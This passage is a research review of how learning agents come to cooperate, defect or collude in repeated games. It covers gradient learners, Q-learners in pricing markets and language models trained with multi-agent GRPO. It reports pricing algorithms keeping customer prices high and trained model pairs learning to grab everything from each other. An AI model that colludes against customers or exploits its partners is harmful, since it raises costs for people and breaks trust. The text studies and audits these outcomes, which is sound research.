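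Every learner in both populations next reached the lowest possible forgiveness, 0.001. The average p was higher in the population with equal learning rates, but the population with varied rates had the highest individual values. With equal rates, p then fell until everyone always defected. With varied rates, the strong reciprocators made cooperation more rewarding than defection, first for one another and eventually for the rest. By step 5,800, every learner had p = 0.999, and average forgiveness had recovered to 0.41. The population then moved slowly toward generous tit-for-tat with q close to 0.5.

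Two players using this generous tit-for-tat each earn 0.499 per round, compared with 0.0005 for two that always defect and 0.4995 for two that always cooperate.

To find out when the outcome was decided, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they switched all its learners to the same rate, as long as that rate was low enough. The population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection when they introduced variation. Varied rates mattered only because they preserved some strong reciprocators through the collapse.

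The result also depends on the game and the number of learners. Cooperation became more common as b/c increased, and greater variation in learning rates allowed it at lower values of b/c, though in some games no amount of variation was enough. Under the same conditions, groups of 10 cooperated only some of the time, while groups of 1,000 almost always reached the same outcome. An agent in ordinary self-play can't benefit from variation in learning rates because its copies learn at the same rate.

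### When the outcome is certain

For some populations, the distribution of p after forgiveness has collapsed is enough to prove where they will end up. Let s be a learner's degree of reciprocity, which at this stage is p − 0.001. Wolfe and Plotkin define two quantities:

- P is the sum of (bs − c)(1 + s) over all learners with s above c/b, divided by the size of the population.
- Q is the sum of (c − bs)(1 + s) over all learners with s below c/b, divided by the size of the population.

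P measures how strongly the good reciprocators encourage cooperation, and Q measures how strongly the others discourage it. The difference P − Q determines whether a learner that always defects would gain by raising its p. Such a learner benefits least from reciprocal partners, so if it would gain, every other learner would too.

A third quantity, U, is the most encouragement any learner could receive. It is P − Q with each term in P divided by (1 − 0.998s)². Strong reciprocators respond more to one another because each act of cooperation keeps prompting others for longer, and the division gives this effect the greatest possible weight.

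Wolfe and Plotkin's Theorem 1 gives two conditions, which hold whatever the learning rates:

- If U < 0, every learner reaches always-defect in a finite number of steps.
- If P > Q and forgiveness stays at its minimum, every learner reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps.

Suppose a population contains only learners with s = 0.9 and learners with s = 0, and that c/b is 0.5. If the strong reciprocators make up less than about 0.7% of the population, it is certain to end in defection. If they make up more than about 40%, the condition for tit-for-tat holds. The theorem doesn't determine the outcome for proportions in between.

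Both simulated populations were in this undecided range when their forgiveness first collapsed. The population with equal learning rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The population with varied rates began to forgive again before it met the condition for tit-for-tat.

That condition is also somewhat artificial, because forgiveness doesn't stay at its minimum. Once every learner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, they all gain by forgiving more. Wolfe and Plotkin therefore proved that some populations must end in defection, but not that any population free to change both p and q must end in cooperation.

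### Recovery from small disturbances

Generous tit-for-tat is a fragile resting point. A partner using it has a degree of reciprocity of exactly c/b, so the learner earns the same whatever it does and has no incentive either to change its strategy or to keep it.

Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed a population of 250 learners at this point by raising everyone's forgiveness by one millionth. This put their degree of reciprocity just below c/b, so defecting became slightly profitable. With equal learning rates, the population moved all the way to always-defect. With varied rates, it also drifted away at first, but the slow learners kept a high p and the population eventually returned.

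They then displaced a random share of the learners by up to 0.01 in random directions, in 500 populations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates. All of the populations with varied rates recovered, but none with equal rates did. The result for equal rates follows from their proof about identical learners. The result for varied rates rests on simulation alone, because the proof doesn't cover learners with different displacements.

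The disturbances were small, and all the agents kept learning. The tests therefore don't show whether cooperation would survive the arrival of partners that always defect.

### Random fluctuation

Randomness can preserve reciprocity too. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random change to every update, even a population with equal learning rates ended up close to generous tit-for-tat. Of 1,000 isolated pairs with random changes, however, 98.9% were cooperating in less than 5% of rounds by step 1,240, while the rest stayed close to full cooperation. The random changes were ten times smaller in the pairs than in the least noisy population, so the number of partners may not be the only reason for the difference.

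Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that noise could help a pair of agents cooperate. The agents used temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that includes Q-learning, and chose the action with the higher estimated value in their tables, apart from occasional random moves. One version of the game had payoffs of T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. The agents valued the future highly, with δ = 0.99 in the main comparisons.

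Barfuss and Meylahn first removed noise by letting the agents learn from exact average payoffs. At most 40–50% of starting points then led to Pavlov, the only equilibrium in which cooperation reliably recovers from mistakes. When the agents instead learned from batches of a few thousand rounds, whose averages vary by chance, the share rose to more than 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that this variation moves agents away from always-defect and grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov.

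These agents can also change their behaviour more abruptly than gradient learners. If a noisy estimate reverses the order of two values in the table, an agent switches from almost always defecting in that situation to almost always cooperating. A gradient learner would have to pass through all the probabilities in between, and its payoff might fall at every step.

The finding doesn't carry over directly to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because Pavlov isn't an equilibrium there at any δ below 1. Cooperation also took about 100,000 rounds to appear when the agents learned in batches, and about a million when they updated after every round. Too much experimentation prevented cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn think Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between learners because their trials had too few rounds and too little experimentation.

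### Many partners, met briefly

Nothing else encourages a naive learner to cooperate when it keeps the same unresponsive partner. McAvoy and colleagues tested what happens when learners keep changing partners. Their 1,000 learners played games averaging 10,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and took one gradient step after each game. The learners could respond to both players' previous moves, and all had the same learning rate.

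When each learner kept one partner, most pairs ended near mutual defection, and the average payoff settled slightly above 1. With new random pairs for every game, the average fell at first, then rose to 3 as the whole population learned to cooperate. The population also learned to cooperate when learners, instead of calculating gradients, tried small random changes and kept those that raised their payoff.

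McAvoy and colleagues traced the recovery to a minority of learners close to tit-for-tat, using a simpler version of the model in which players responded only to their partner's last move. Most learners drifted toward always-defect at first because they rarely met anyone who made cooperation worthwhile. The few that continued to reciprocate then gained by cooperating more reliably and forgiving more. Defectors who met them also gained by cooperating, and the improvement spread.

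This is much like what happened with varied learning rates. It is puzzling because McAvoy and colleagues' learners cooperated even though they all had the same rate, while Wolfe and Plotkin's population with equal rates defected. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to the brief, random encounters. But in McAvoy and colleagues' equation for an infinite population, each learner moves according to the average effect of its possible encounters. Except when a probability reaches 0 or 1, this is close to playing everyone at once, yet cooperation still emerges.

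The payoffs may explain part of the difference. Near mutual defection, the reciprocity threshold is 0.25 in McAvoy and colleagues' game and 0.5 in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations, so a small group of reciprocators can revive cooperation more easily in the first game. The learning rates also differ, at 0.001 and 0.2 respectively. Neither paper tests these features one at a time to show which matters most.

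Changing partners doesn't always prevent defection. Groups only slightly larger than two didn't reliably cooperate, and a population in which everyone starts with always-defect can never escape it. Changing partners also made it harder for learners to coordinate in a game where two players do best by choosing different actions, whereas fixed pairs quickly learned who should do which.

### Forgetting and cycles

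Imperfect memory can sustain reciprocity even between just two players. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, modelled two players who choose among always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat before each ten-round game. Each player scores all three strategies by what they would have earned against the partner's past choices and uses the higher-scoring ones more often. The model subtracts a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff because it is more complex.

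Players who gave equal weight to all past games ended up close to always-defect. When they gave somewhat less weight to older games, they could settle on a mixture of mostly tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. Forgetting limits how far a strategy's score can fall behind, so tit-for-tat remains in use even after it has done badly for a while. When players forgot very quickly, they could no longer tell which strategy was better and chose almost at random.

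The cooperative mixture was steady only if the players observed many of each other's choices before updating. With just ten observations, chance errors kept pushing them away from it, and they swung back and forth between cooperation and defection. The size of the swings was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

Galla's players had an advantage over the other learners because tit-for-tat was one of their available strategies from the start. They didn't have to develop strong reciprocity through small changes to p and q, a step at which naive gradient learners usually fail.

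### When one learner exploits the other

Two naive learners can also end up cooperating unequally. Fujimoto and Kaneko studied pairs that followed the same learning rule and could respond to the partner's last move. They ran the learning process from 10,000 starting points with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some pairs ended in full cooperation or full defection, but many stopped in between, with one player cooperating more than the other and earning less. Small differences at the start could determine which outcome a pair reached.

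Fujimoto and Kaneko's formula gives such a resting point when, for example, A cooperates with probability 0.56 after B cooperates and 0.15 after B defects, and B cooperates with probability 0.87 after A cooperates and 0.42 after A defects. In the long run, A cooperates in 40% of rounds and B in 60%. A averages about 2.76 points a round and B about 1.76.

Neither A nor B can gain by changing only its own probabilities. Against a partner like this, a learner's payoff rises and then falls as it cooperates more, so its best level of cooperation is between never and always. A and B are each at their best level, but B's is higher because they respond differently.

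Such intermediate resting points exist only if T + S is greater than R + P. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised R from 3 to 4.5, every pair ended in full cooperation or full defection. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, T + S always equals R + P, so a learner's payoff rises or falls in a straight line as it cooperates more. Their model therefore excludes this form of exploitation, as do the average payoffs of Trust-and-Split. With the standard payoffs, B can remain in an unequal arrangement even though it is trained only to raise its own payoff. It still earns more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, and if it cooperated less, it would lose more from A's response than it gained.

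## When Q-learning agents cooperate, and whether threats sustain it

Unlike gradient learners, Q-learning agents can switch abruptly from defecting to cooperating. Pairs of them sometimes learn to cooperate even though each seeks only its own payoff. It is harder to tell why they keep cooperating. Each may have learned that the other will punish a defection, or perhaps neither has learned that defecting would increase its payoff.

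### The Q-learning update

A Q-learning agent's table has an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the situation is usually the pair of moves from the previous round, which gives eight entries. Each estimates the return from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. When the agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, it revises the entry it has just used:

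Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for the new situation, and the learning rate α sets how much weight new experience receives.

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and both agents cooperated in the last round. One agent's entries for this situation are 20 for defecting and 19.9 for cooperating, so it defects and receives 5. If its best entry for the new situation is 15, the round was worth 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5, and the entry for defecting falls to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 18.5 = 19.85. That is below the 19.9 for cooperating, so the agent will cooperate again the next time both have cooperated.

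The entry fell even though the agent had just received the highest payoff in the game, because its estimate of future payoffs is low in the state where it has defected and its partner has cooperated. This is how Q-learning accounts for retaliation. The agent also explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε, because it can't correct a wrong estimate for an action it never tries.

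### From distrust to trust

In the trust game, Zheng and colleagues found that pairs of Q-learners first became distrustful and then learned to trust each other. The agents swapped roles every round, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. At first, they sent money about half the time and returned a share about half the time. Both rates then fell until about round 100, but in the long run most agents both sent money and returned a share.

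The decline occurs because keeping the money earns a trustee more at first, which raises the Q-table entry for keeping. Trustors then lose money on average and stop sending it.

But once trustors send nothing, a trustee gets 0 whatever it chooses, so keeping the money loses its advantage. Some trustees go back to choosing "return". By then, trustors have begun to send money after a trustee chooses "return" and to withhold it after a betrayal. A trustee that returns a share therefore receives more money later, which raises its Q-value for returning, and trustors gain more by sending.

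The timing depends on the agents' learning and exploration rates. Zheng and colleagues started both rates high and lowered them gradually. By their formulas, the learning rate (α) was still 0.6 at round 100, and agents still chose at random 40% of the time. When both rates stayed at their low final values throughout, the agents reached the same outcome but took much longer.

Trust did not develop when α was 0.9, because each new experience almost erased the previous ones. This happened even when δ was high enough to make trust worth keeping. Trust also did not develop at δ = 0.1, where the agents valued future rewards too little for honesty to be an equilibrium.

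Trust also developed only if the share ω that the trustee returns was above 1/g, so that the trustor made a profit, and below about 0.8. The upper limit is puzzling because, with g = 3 and δ = 0.9, the threat of never sending money again would make it worthwhile for the trustee to return any share above one third. The agents respond only to their own payoffs, so the limit must come from how they learn or how mildly they punish, rather than from the desire for a fair division that Zheng and colleagues suggest.

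The punishment is mild because a trustee can regain trust without returning any money. It chooses between returning and keeping even when it has received nothing, and both agents observe the choice. If roles were fixed, a trustee could keep 3 units, choose "return" in the next round when there was nothing to return, and then receive and keep another 3. With any discounting, that is worth more than the 1.5 per round it would earn by always returning, so withholding money after a betrayal doesn't necessarily make betrayal unprofitable.

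### From always-defect to Pavlov

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners can learn to abandon permanent defection. Their two agents share one Q-table and start by always defecting. They then move to lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection, and finally to Pavlov.

The proof requires Pavlov to be an equilibrium, which rules out payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It can be followed with the payoffs 6, 4, 1 and 0, δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and no exploration. Suppose the shared table starts like this:

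| Previous round | Entry for cooperating | Entry for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 20 | 22 |
| Both cooperated | 30 | 32 |

Defecting also has the higher entry after a round in which only one agent cooperated, so both agents start by defecting.

1. **Always-defect.** Both agents receive 1 in every round. Their entry for defecting after mutual defection sinks toward 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the value of defecting forever. After 19 rounds it drops below 20, the entry for cooperating, which hasn't changed because neither agent has tried it.
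2. **Lose-shift.** Both now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so their payoffs alternate between 4 and 1. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 32, and after four rounds it is below 30.
3. **Pavlov.** Both now cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. The entry for doing so rises from 30 toward 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and they never switch back.

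The agents escape because their table overestimates the value of cooperating with a partner that always defects. If the entry for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 10, they would have defected forever. If the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 24.2, the value of continuing to alternate, they would never have moved beyond lose-shift. That entry must also start below 40, the true value of permanent cooperation, so that it doesn't fall once the agents cooperate. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, the agents failed to reach Pavlov whenever the starting table violated one of the proof's conditions.

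Agents that share a table also switch to cooperation in the same round, which removes a serious risk. With separate tables, the first to switch could receive 0 and lower its estimate of cooperation's value. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their proof, but it isn't essential in practice, since Barfuss and Meylahn's agents had separate tables and often reached Pavlov too.

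With exploration, the agents still reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability if α and ε are small enough. At ε = 0.2, Pavlov was no longer an equilibrium in the simulated game, and no run led to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the table with a small neural network. They trained it first against a random partner and then against itself, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

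In the version without exploration, the agents never learn to punish. The two always make the same move as each other, so neither ever sees the other defect alone. They would defect after one of them defected alone only because the starting Q-table favours defection in that state. With these payoffs, the threat of that response would deter a defector, even though the agents have never carried it out.

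### Traps

Less favourable starting values can leave agents stuck defecting. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studied agents that have no memory of the previous round and keep one value estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. If both agents favour defection, an agent that tries cooperating will probably do so alone, which lowers its estimate of cooperation further. Compte calls this a Q-trap.

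To escape mutual defection, both agents must try cooperating in the same round. Suppose each agent chooses at random in 1% of rounds, and half of those choices are to cooperate. Each then cooperates alone about once in 200 rounds, but both cooperate in the same round only about once in 40,000. Random variation in payoffs makes escape even harder if it affects each agent separately, because the two are then less likely to switch at the same time.

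Compte's remedy is to let agents add a fixed bonus to their estimate of the value of cooperating when they choose a move. Agents can end up cooperating more even when each picks the bonus that maximizes its own long-run payoff. Too large a bonus makes an agent easy to exploit. If it always cooperates, an ordinary Q-learner will eventually discover through exploration that defecting against it yields a higher payoff.

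### Deterrence and undiscovered gains

Agents that cooperate in every round may do so for different reasons. Their cooperation is threat-backed if the partner's response makes every deviation unprofitable, including those lasting several rounds. It is error-backed if some deviation would be profitable but the agents haven't discovered it. The table shows what an agent would gain from a single defection at δ = 0.9.

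| Both agents play | T, R, P, S | Gain now | Discounted loss in the next round | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Pavlov | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Always-cooperate | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three pairs cooperate in every round, so someone who saw only their moves couldn't tell them apart. Only the cooperation in the first row is threat-backed. The agents in the second row would also retaliate, but too briefly to make defection a mistake.

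Usui and Ueda's learner mistakenly kept cooperating with a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.2 because it had not learned that defecting paid more. Such cooperation may end when an agent explores more or meets a partner that has learned this.

### High prices and the case for punishment

Economists have examined this question most closely in pricing, where they call cooperation between sellers collusion because customers pay higher prices as a result. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where several competitors used them. Such data don't show whether threats kept margins high.

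Much of the debate concerns an experiment that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, describe and repeat it. Two firms each choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and each unit costs 1 to make. Firm 1's sales are

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

and firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices exchanged. A lower price wins customers from the other firm.

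In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximizes joint profit, is about 1.93. By the formula, each firm earns about 0.22 when both charge the equilibrium price and 0.34 when both charge the monopoly price. A firm can defect by undercutting its rival. If it cuts its price to 1.66 while the rival stays at the monopoly price, it earns 0.41 and the rival earns 0.20. If each firm threatened to respond to undercutting by returning permanently to the equilibrium price, monopoly pricing would be worth keeping at any δ above about 0.4. The agents had a δ of 0.95, so threats could sustain high prices, but this doesn't show whether the agents had learned to make them.

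Calvano and colleagues tested whether threats sustain cooperation by forcing one trained agent to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival lowered its price too, and both prices then returned to their earlier level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso obtained the same pattern with 1,024 pairs of agents. On average, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. In 92% of pairs, the agent that made the cut lost more afterwards than it had gained.

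### High prices without threats

Agents can also keep prices high without being able to punish. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza studied Q-learners with no memory, which can't treat a rival differently after it undercuts them. They called the resulting cooperation spontaneous coupling. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) trace this cooperation to errors that the two agents share when they rarely explore.

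Both agents' estimates depend on the same joint moves, so they tend to rise and fall together. When both agents defect for a while, their estimates for defecting fall. If their estimates for cooperating are still high, both may switch back at about the same time. Each agent's update then credits its own move with the improvement, although it was due largely to the partner switching too. This can repeatedly bring them back to cooperation if they don't start in a trap.

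Chica and colleagues prove that agents with a memory can get stuck at high prices for an even simpler reason, which is that they never tried undercutting. Suppose all entries start at zero, and both firms happen to charge the monopoly price throughout exploration. With α = 0.15, a profit of 0.34 raises the entry for that price to about 0.05 after one use. Every other entry is still zero, so when exploration ends the firms go on charging the monopoly price, even though undercutting would be more profitable.

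The same thing can happen at the competitive price, which also brings a positive profit. Chica and colleagues calculate a minimum probability for lock-in from a single path on which both firms choose the same price every time. This proves that lock-in can happen, but that path may be very unlikely. Their model also lets agents learn grim trigger, which makes the threat real if δ is high enough.

### Auditing the punishment

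To find out which explanation fits Calvano and colleagues' setting, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped their agents from learning and then tested them. They first forced one agent to raise its price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, much as it had responded to a cut. This makes the response look less like a reaction to betrayal, though it could still be a threat, because a rule of punishing every departure from the usual price can be part of an equilibrium.

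In 914 pairs, play ended in the same price pattern from all 225 possible combinations of previous prices, so these pairs would recover from any disturbance, whatever its cause. Pairs with random tables returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs. A return to high prices is therefore poor evidence of punishment. It isn't evidence against punishment either, because two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from any situation, and with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 their threat of punishment deters defection.

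The agents did badly with partners they had not trained with. When they faced a grim-trigger partner that began by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four rounds and never cooperated again. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the equilibrium price and the monopoly price to 13%. The table format did not cause these failures, since the researchers could write working punishment rules into the same tables by hand.

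Poor results with strangers don't prove that a pair's own threats are empty. Two agents might each enforce a different price, and each would then treat the other's usual price as a defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso partly answer this objection by showing that prices fell just as far when they mixed agents from pairs that had settled on the same price.

Their strongest evidence comes from calculating the best possible reply to each agent, allowing for any plan over any number of rounds. Switching to this reply would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have gained by switching, so by the strict definition threats sustained cooperation in only one pair.

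Undercutting can be unprofitable in Calvano and colleagues' test even when a better plan exists, because the agent cuts its price once and then goes back to following its own table. That table is unreliable in situations the agent rarely visited during training, so the agent may respond badly to the rival's retaliation. An agent that planned ahead would choose its next moves to suit the rival's response. Checking one-step changes would be enough to rule out a better plan if the check covered every situation, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand Calvano and colleagues to have checked only the situations the pair normally reached.

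The title *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* is nevertheless slightly too strong. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that retaliation made a single price cut unprofitable in most pairs. When they trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best reply fell to 10.4%. The calculation also assumes that the rival has stopped learning, but a rival that kept learning might adapt to the new plan.

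Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the agents fail to find better replies because they explore too few situations. As exploration declines, a pair spends nearly all its time around the same few prices, and most of the Q-table hardly changes. To test this, they divided the price range more finely without lengthening training. Agents settled 64% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price with 15 possible prices, 33% with 50, and 23% with 200. This fits their explanation of why coordination is fragile, although adding prices also changes the learning problem in other ways.

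### Removing the threats

If threats keep prices high, removing them should lower prices. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) developed CURB, a training method to do this. They assume, based on Calvano and colleagues' findings, that punishment sustains collusion.

CURB compares how an agent behaves after its rival has cooperated and after its rival has defected, counting a price below the median of recent prices as a defection. It measures the difference by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action. If a firm choosing between two prices charges the higher one in 90% of rounds after its rival cooperates but in only 20% after its rival defects, the distance is 0.7. CURB multiplies this distance by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the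 agent's reward.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with a large enough λ, no equilibrium that depends on punishment can be a resting point of learning. But two firms could still each charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other did. CURB therefore also gives each agent invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate.

The collusion score is based on profits, where 0 is the single-round equilibrium profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The agents scored 0.88 without intervention and 0.003 with both parts of CURB and λ = 0.2. The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone made little difference.

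These results don't settle what had sustained the high prices. The penalty's partial success suggests that reactions to the rival mattered. Yet agents also needed to be shown that undercutting could be profitable, as one would expect if they hadn't discovered this themselves. The proof doesn't explain the successful runs, because it requires a λ at least as large as the gap between the best and worst payoffs. That gap is about 1 in the units of the pricing experiment, while Sivachandran and Paleja used penalties of 0.5 or less.

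A distance of zero rules out threats, because every working threat requires an agent to behave differently after a defection. But a large distance doesn't show that a threat works. For example, Pavlov has the largest possible distance after a round in which it cooperated, yet with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent gains by defecting against it.

### Testing a new system

The most informative test of a new pair of agents is to stop them learning and look for the best reply to each. If an agent could earn more by changing its behaviour, its cooperation is error-backed, even if its partner retaliates. For agents with small tables, a researcher can calculate the best reply exactly, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. For neural networks, a researcher can instead train a new agent against the frozen one, with plenty of exploration. If the new agent finds a profitable deviation, the cooperation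 of the agent it replaced is error-backed. The new agent may miss such a deviation, so the researcher needs to repeat the training from several starting points before concluding that none exists.

An agent may also have no profitable deviation for reasons unrelated to threats, for instance because defecting brings no gain even in the short run. The researcher should therefore calculate what the same deviation would earn if the partner ignored it and kept cooperating. If the deviation is profitable against a partner that ignores it but not against the real one, the partner's response deters it. With payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, a single defection gains 2 points against a partner that ignores it but loses 0.7 against Pavlov.

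Forced deviations help show what an agent reacts to. They should include unusually generous moves as well as defections. After deviating, the agent should be free to choose its best next move rather than having to return to its old policy. New partners show whether an agent can cooperate outside the pair in which it trained, but they should include some that cooperate on the same terms.

Another check is to let the agents learn again with more exploration. Cooperation that rests on learning errors should weaken as the agents discover profitable deviations, while cooperation sustained by threats should recover if the punishments are short. Grim trigger would fail this check even where its threat works, because one exploratory defection would end cooperation permanently.

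## What happens to language models trained on their own payoff

The learners described so far began with random or arbitrary strategies, but language models start with habits from earlier training. They have learned from a great deal of human writing about trust, fairness and revenge, and their developers have usually trained them further to be helpful and honest. If those habits include enough reciprocity, a model might keep cooperating even when training rewards only its own payoff.

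In many studies of language models in games, researchers only describe a game to the model and record its moves, without changing its weights. These studies show what habits a model has before it is trained on its own payoff. To find out whether those habits last, researchers have to train the model to increase its payoff and see how it plays afterwards.

### How models play when only prompted

Prompted models differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All four of Anthropic's frontier models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Other developers' models changed a lot between versions. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5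 Mini), while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash).

The exact ranking is uncertain because the models didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played against both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A model that copies its partner will cooperate more when its partners do, so some of the differences between models may come from their opponents.

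Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected, which gives its degree of reciprocity.

| Prompted model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Degree of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

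In a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is always worthwhile with a partner whose degree of reciprocity is above 0.67. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro exceed this level. But Affonso's figures combine several games, and the models knew how many rounds each game had. In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did.

Showing a prompted model more of the past can make it less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds visible. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time with two rounds visible and 9.5% with 80. The models were told that each round had a 99% chance of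 being followed by another, so enough future rounds were likely to make continued cooperation worthwhile.

The decline in cooperation depended on what the history contained. When Liu and colleagues replaced the history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. A long history includes old defections, and a model that responds to all of them may punish a partner long after a tit-for-tat player would have forgiven it. Cooperation often declined less when the models chose without writing out their reasoning.

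### How multi-agent GRPO works

The main training method in these experiments is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In its original form, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

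A repeated game makes this comparison expensive. Each move has its own prompt, which includes everything that has happened so far, so the method would need several continuations from every point in every game. Piche and colleagues compare K complete games instead. For round t of game k,

advantage = Gₜ in game k − the average of Gₜ in the other K − 1 games.

Gₜ is the agent's own return from round t onwards. All tokens the agent writes in a turn receive the same advantage, and training makes them more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each agent is trained separately on its own rewards, which makes the method multi-agent.

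The ninth round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows what the method can and cannot learn. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the learner plays four games. In round 9, its partner cooperates in all four games, while the learner cooperates in two and defects in two. The learner always defects in round 10.

| Partner's move in round 10 | Return after cooperating | Return after defecting | Advantage of cooperating | Advantage of defecting |
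|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects regardless | 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 | 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 | −1.33 | +1.33 |
| Copies the learner's last move | 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 | 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 | +1.07 | −1.07 |

Training makes an agent more likely to defect against a partner that doesn't respond to its moves, and more likely to cooperate with one that retaliates. But the return Gₜ counts payoffs only until the end of the game, so an agent trained this way is still a naive learner.

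### Trained pairs become greedy

Piche and colleagues used this method to train Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played ten-round games against its own latest version. Training changed only a small set of added weights.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and Split No-Comm, a splitting game without messages. Piche and colleagues removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma and called its moves A and B, so that the models would be less likely to repeat what their training data said about it. In Split No-Comm, the players divide three kinds of items, and an item of a given kind is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player. Both players are shown all the values, so neither can lie about them. The cooperative plan gives each item to the player for whom it is worth more and splits the items that are worth the same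 to both.

The table shows average payoffs per round, calculated from the rules.

| Game | Both greedy | Both cooperate | Greedy player against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 141.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 52.5 |

In all three games, every model ended up with about the payoff that two greedy players would get. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above that level and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models' payoffs rose for a while before falling back, perhaps because the models learned how to play the game before they learned to exploit each other. The Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs in these games and went straight to greedy play without first cooperating much.

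Even in Trust-and-Split, where exploiting a cooperator raises a player's payoff by only 5%, the trained pairs earned 45% less than two cooperators would have. This fits the theory of naive learners, under which even a small gain leads them to defect if their partner doesn't respond to greed.

The agents in Trust-and-Split still told each other the truth about their hands, but then both claimed all the coins. A lie gains nothing when the partner will claim everything whatever it hears, so training gives an agent no incentive to stop telling the truth. Honest messages between trained agents are therefore not a sign that they will cooperate.

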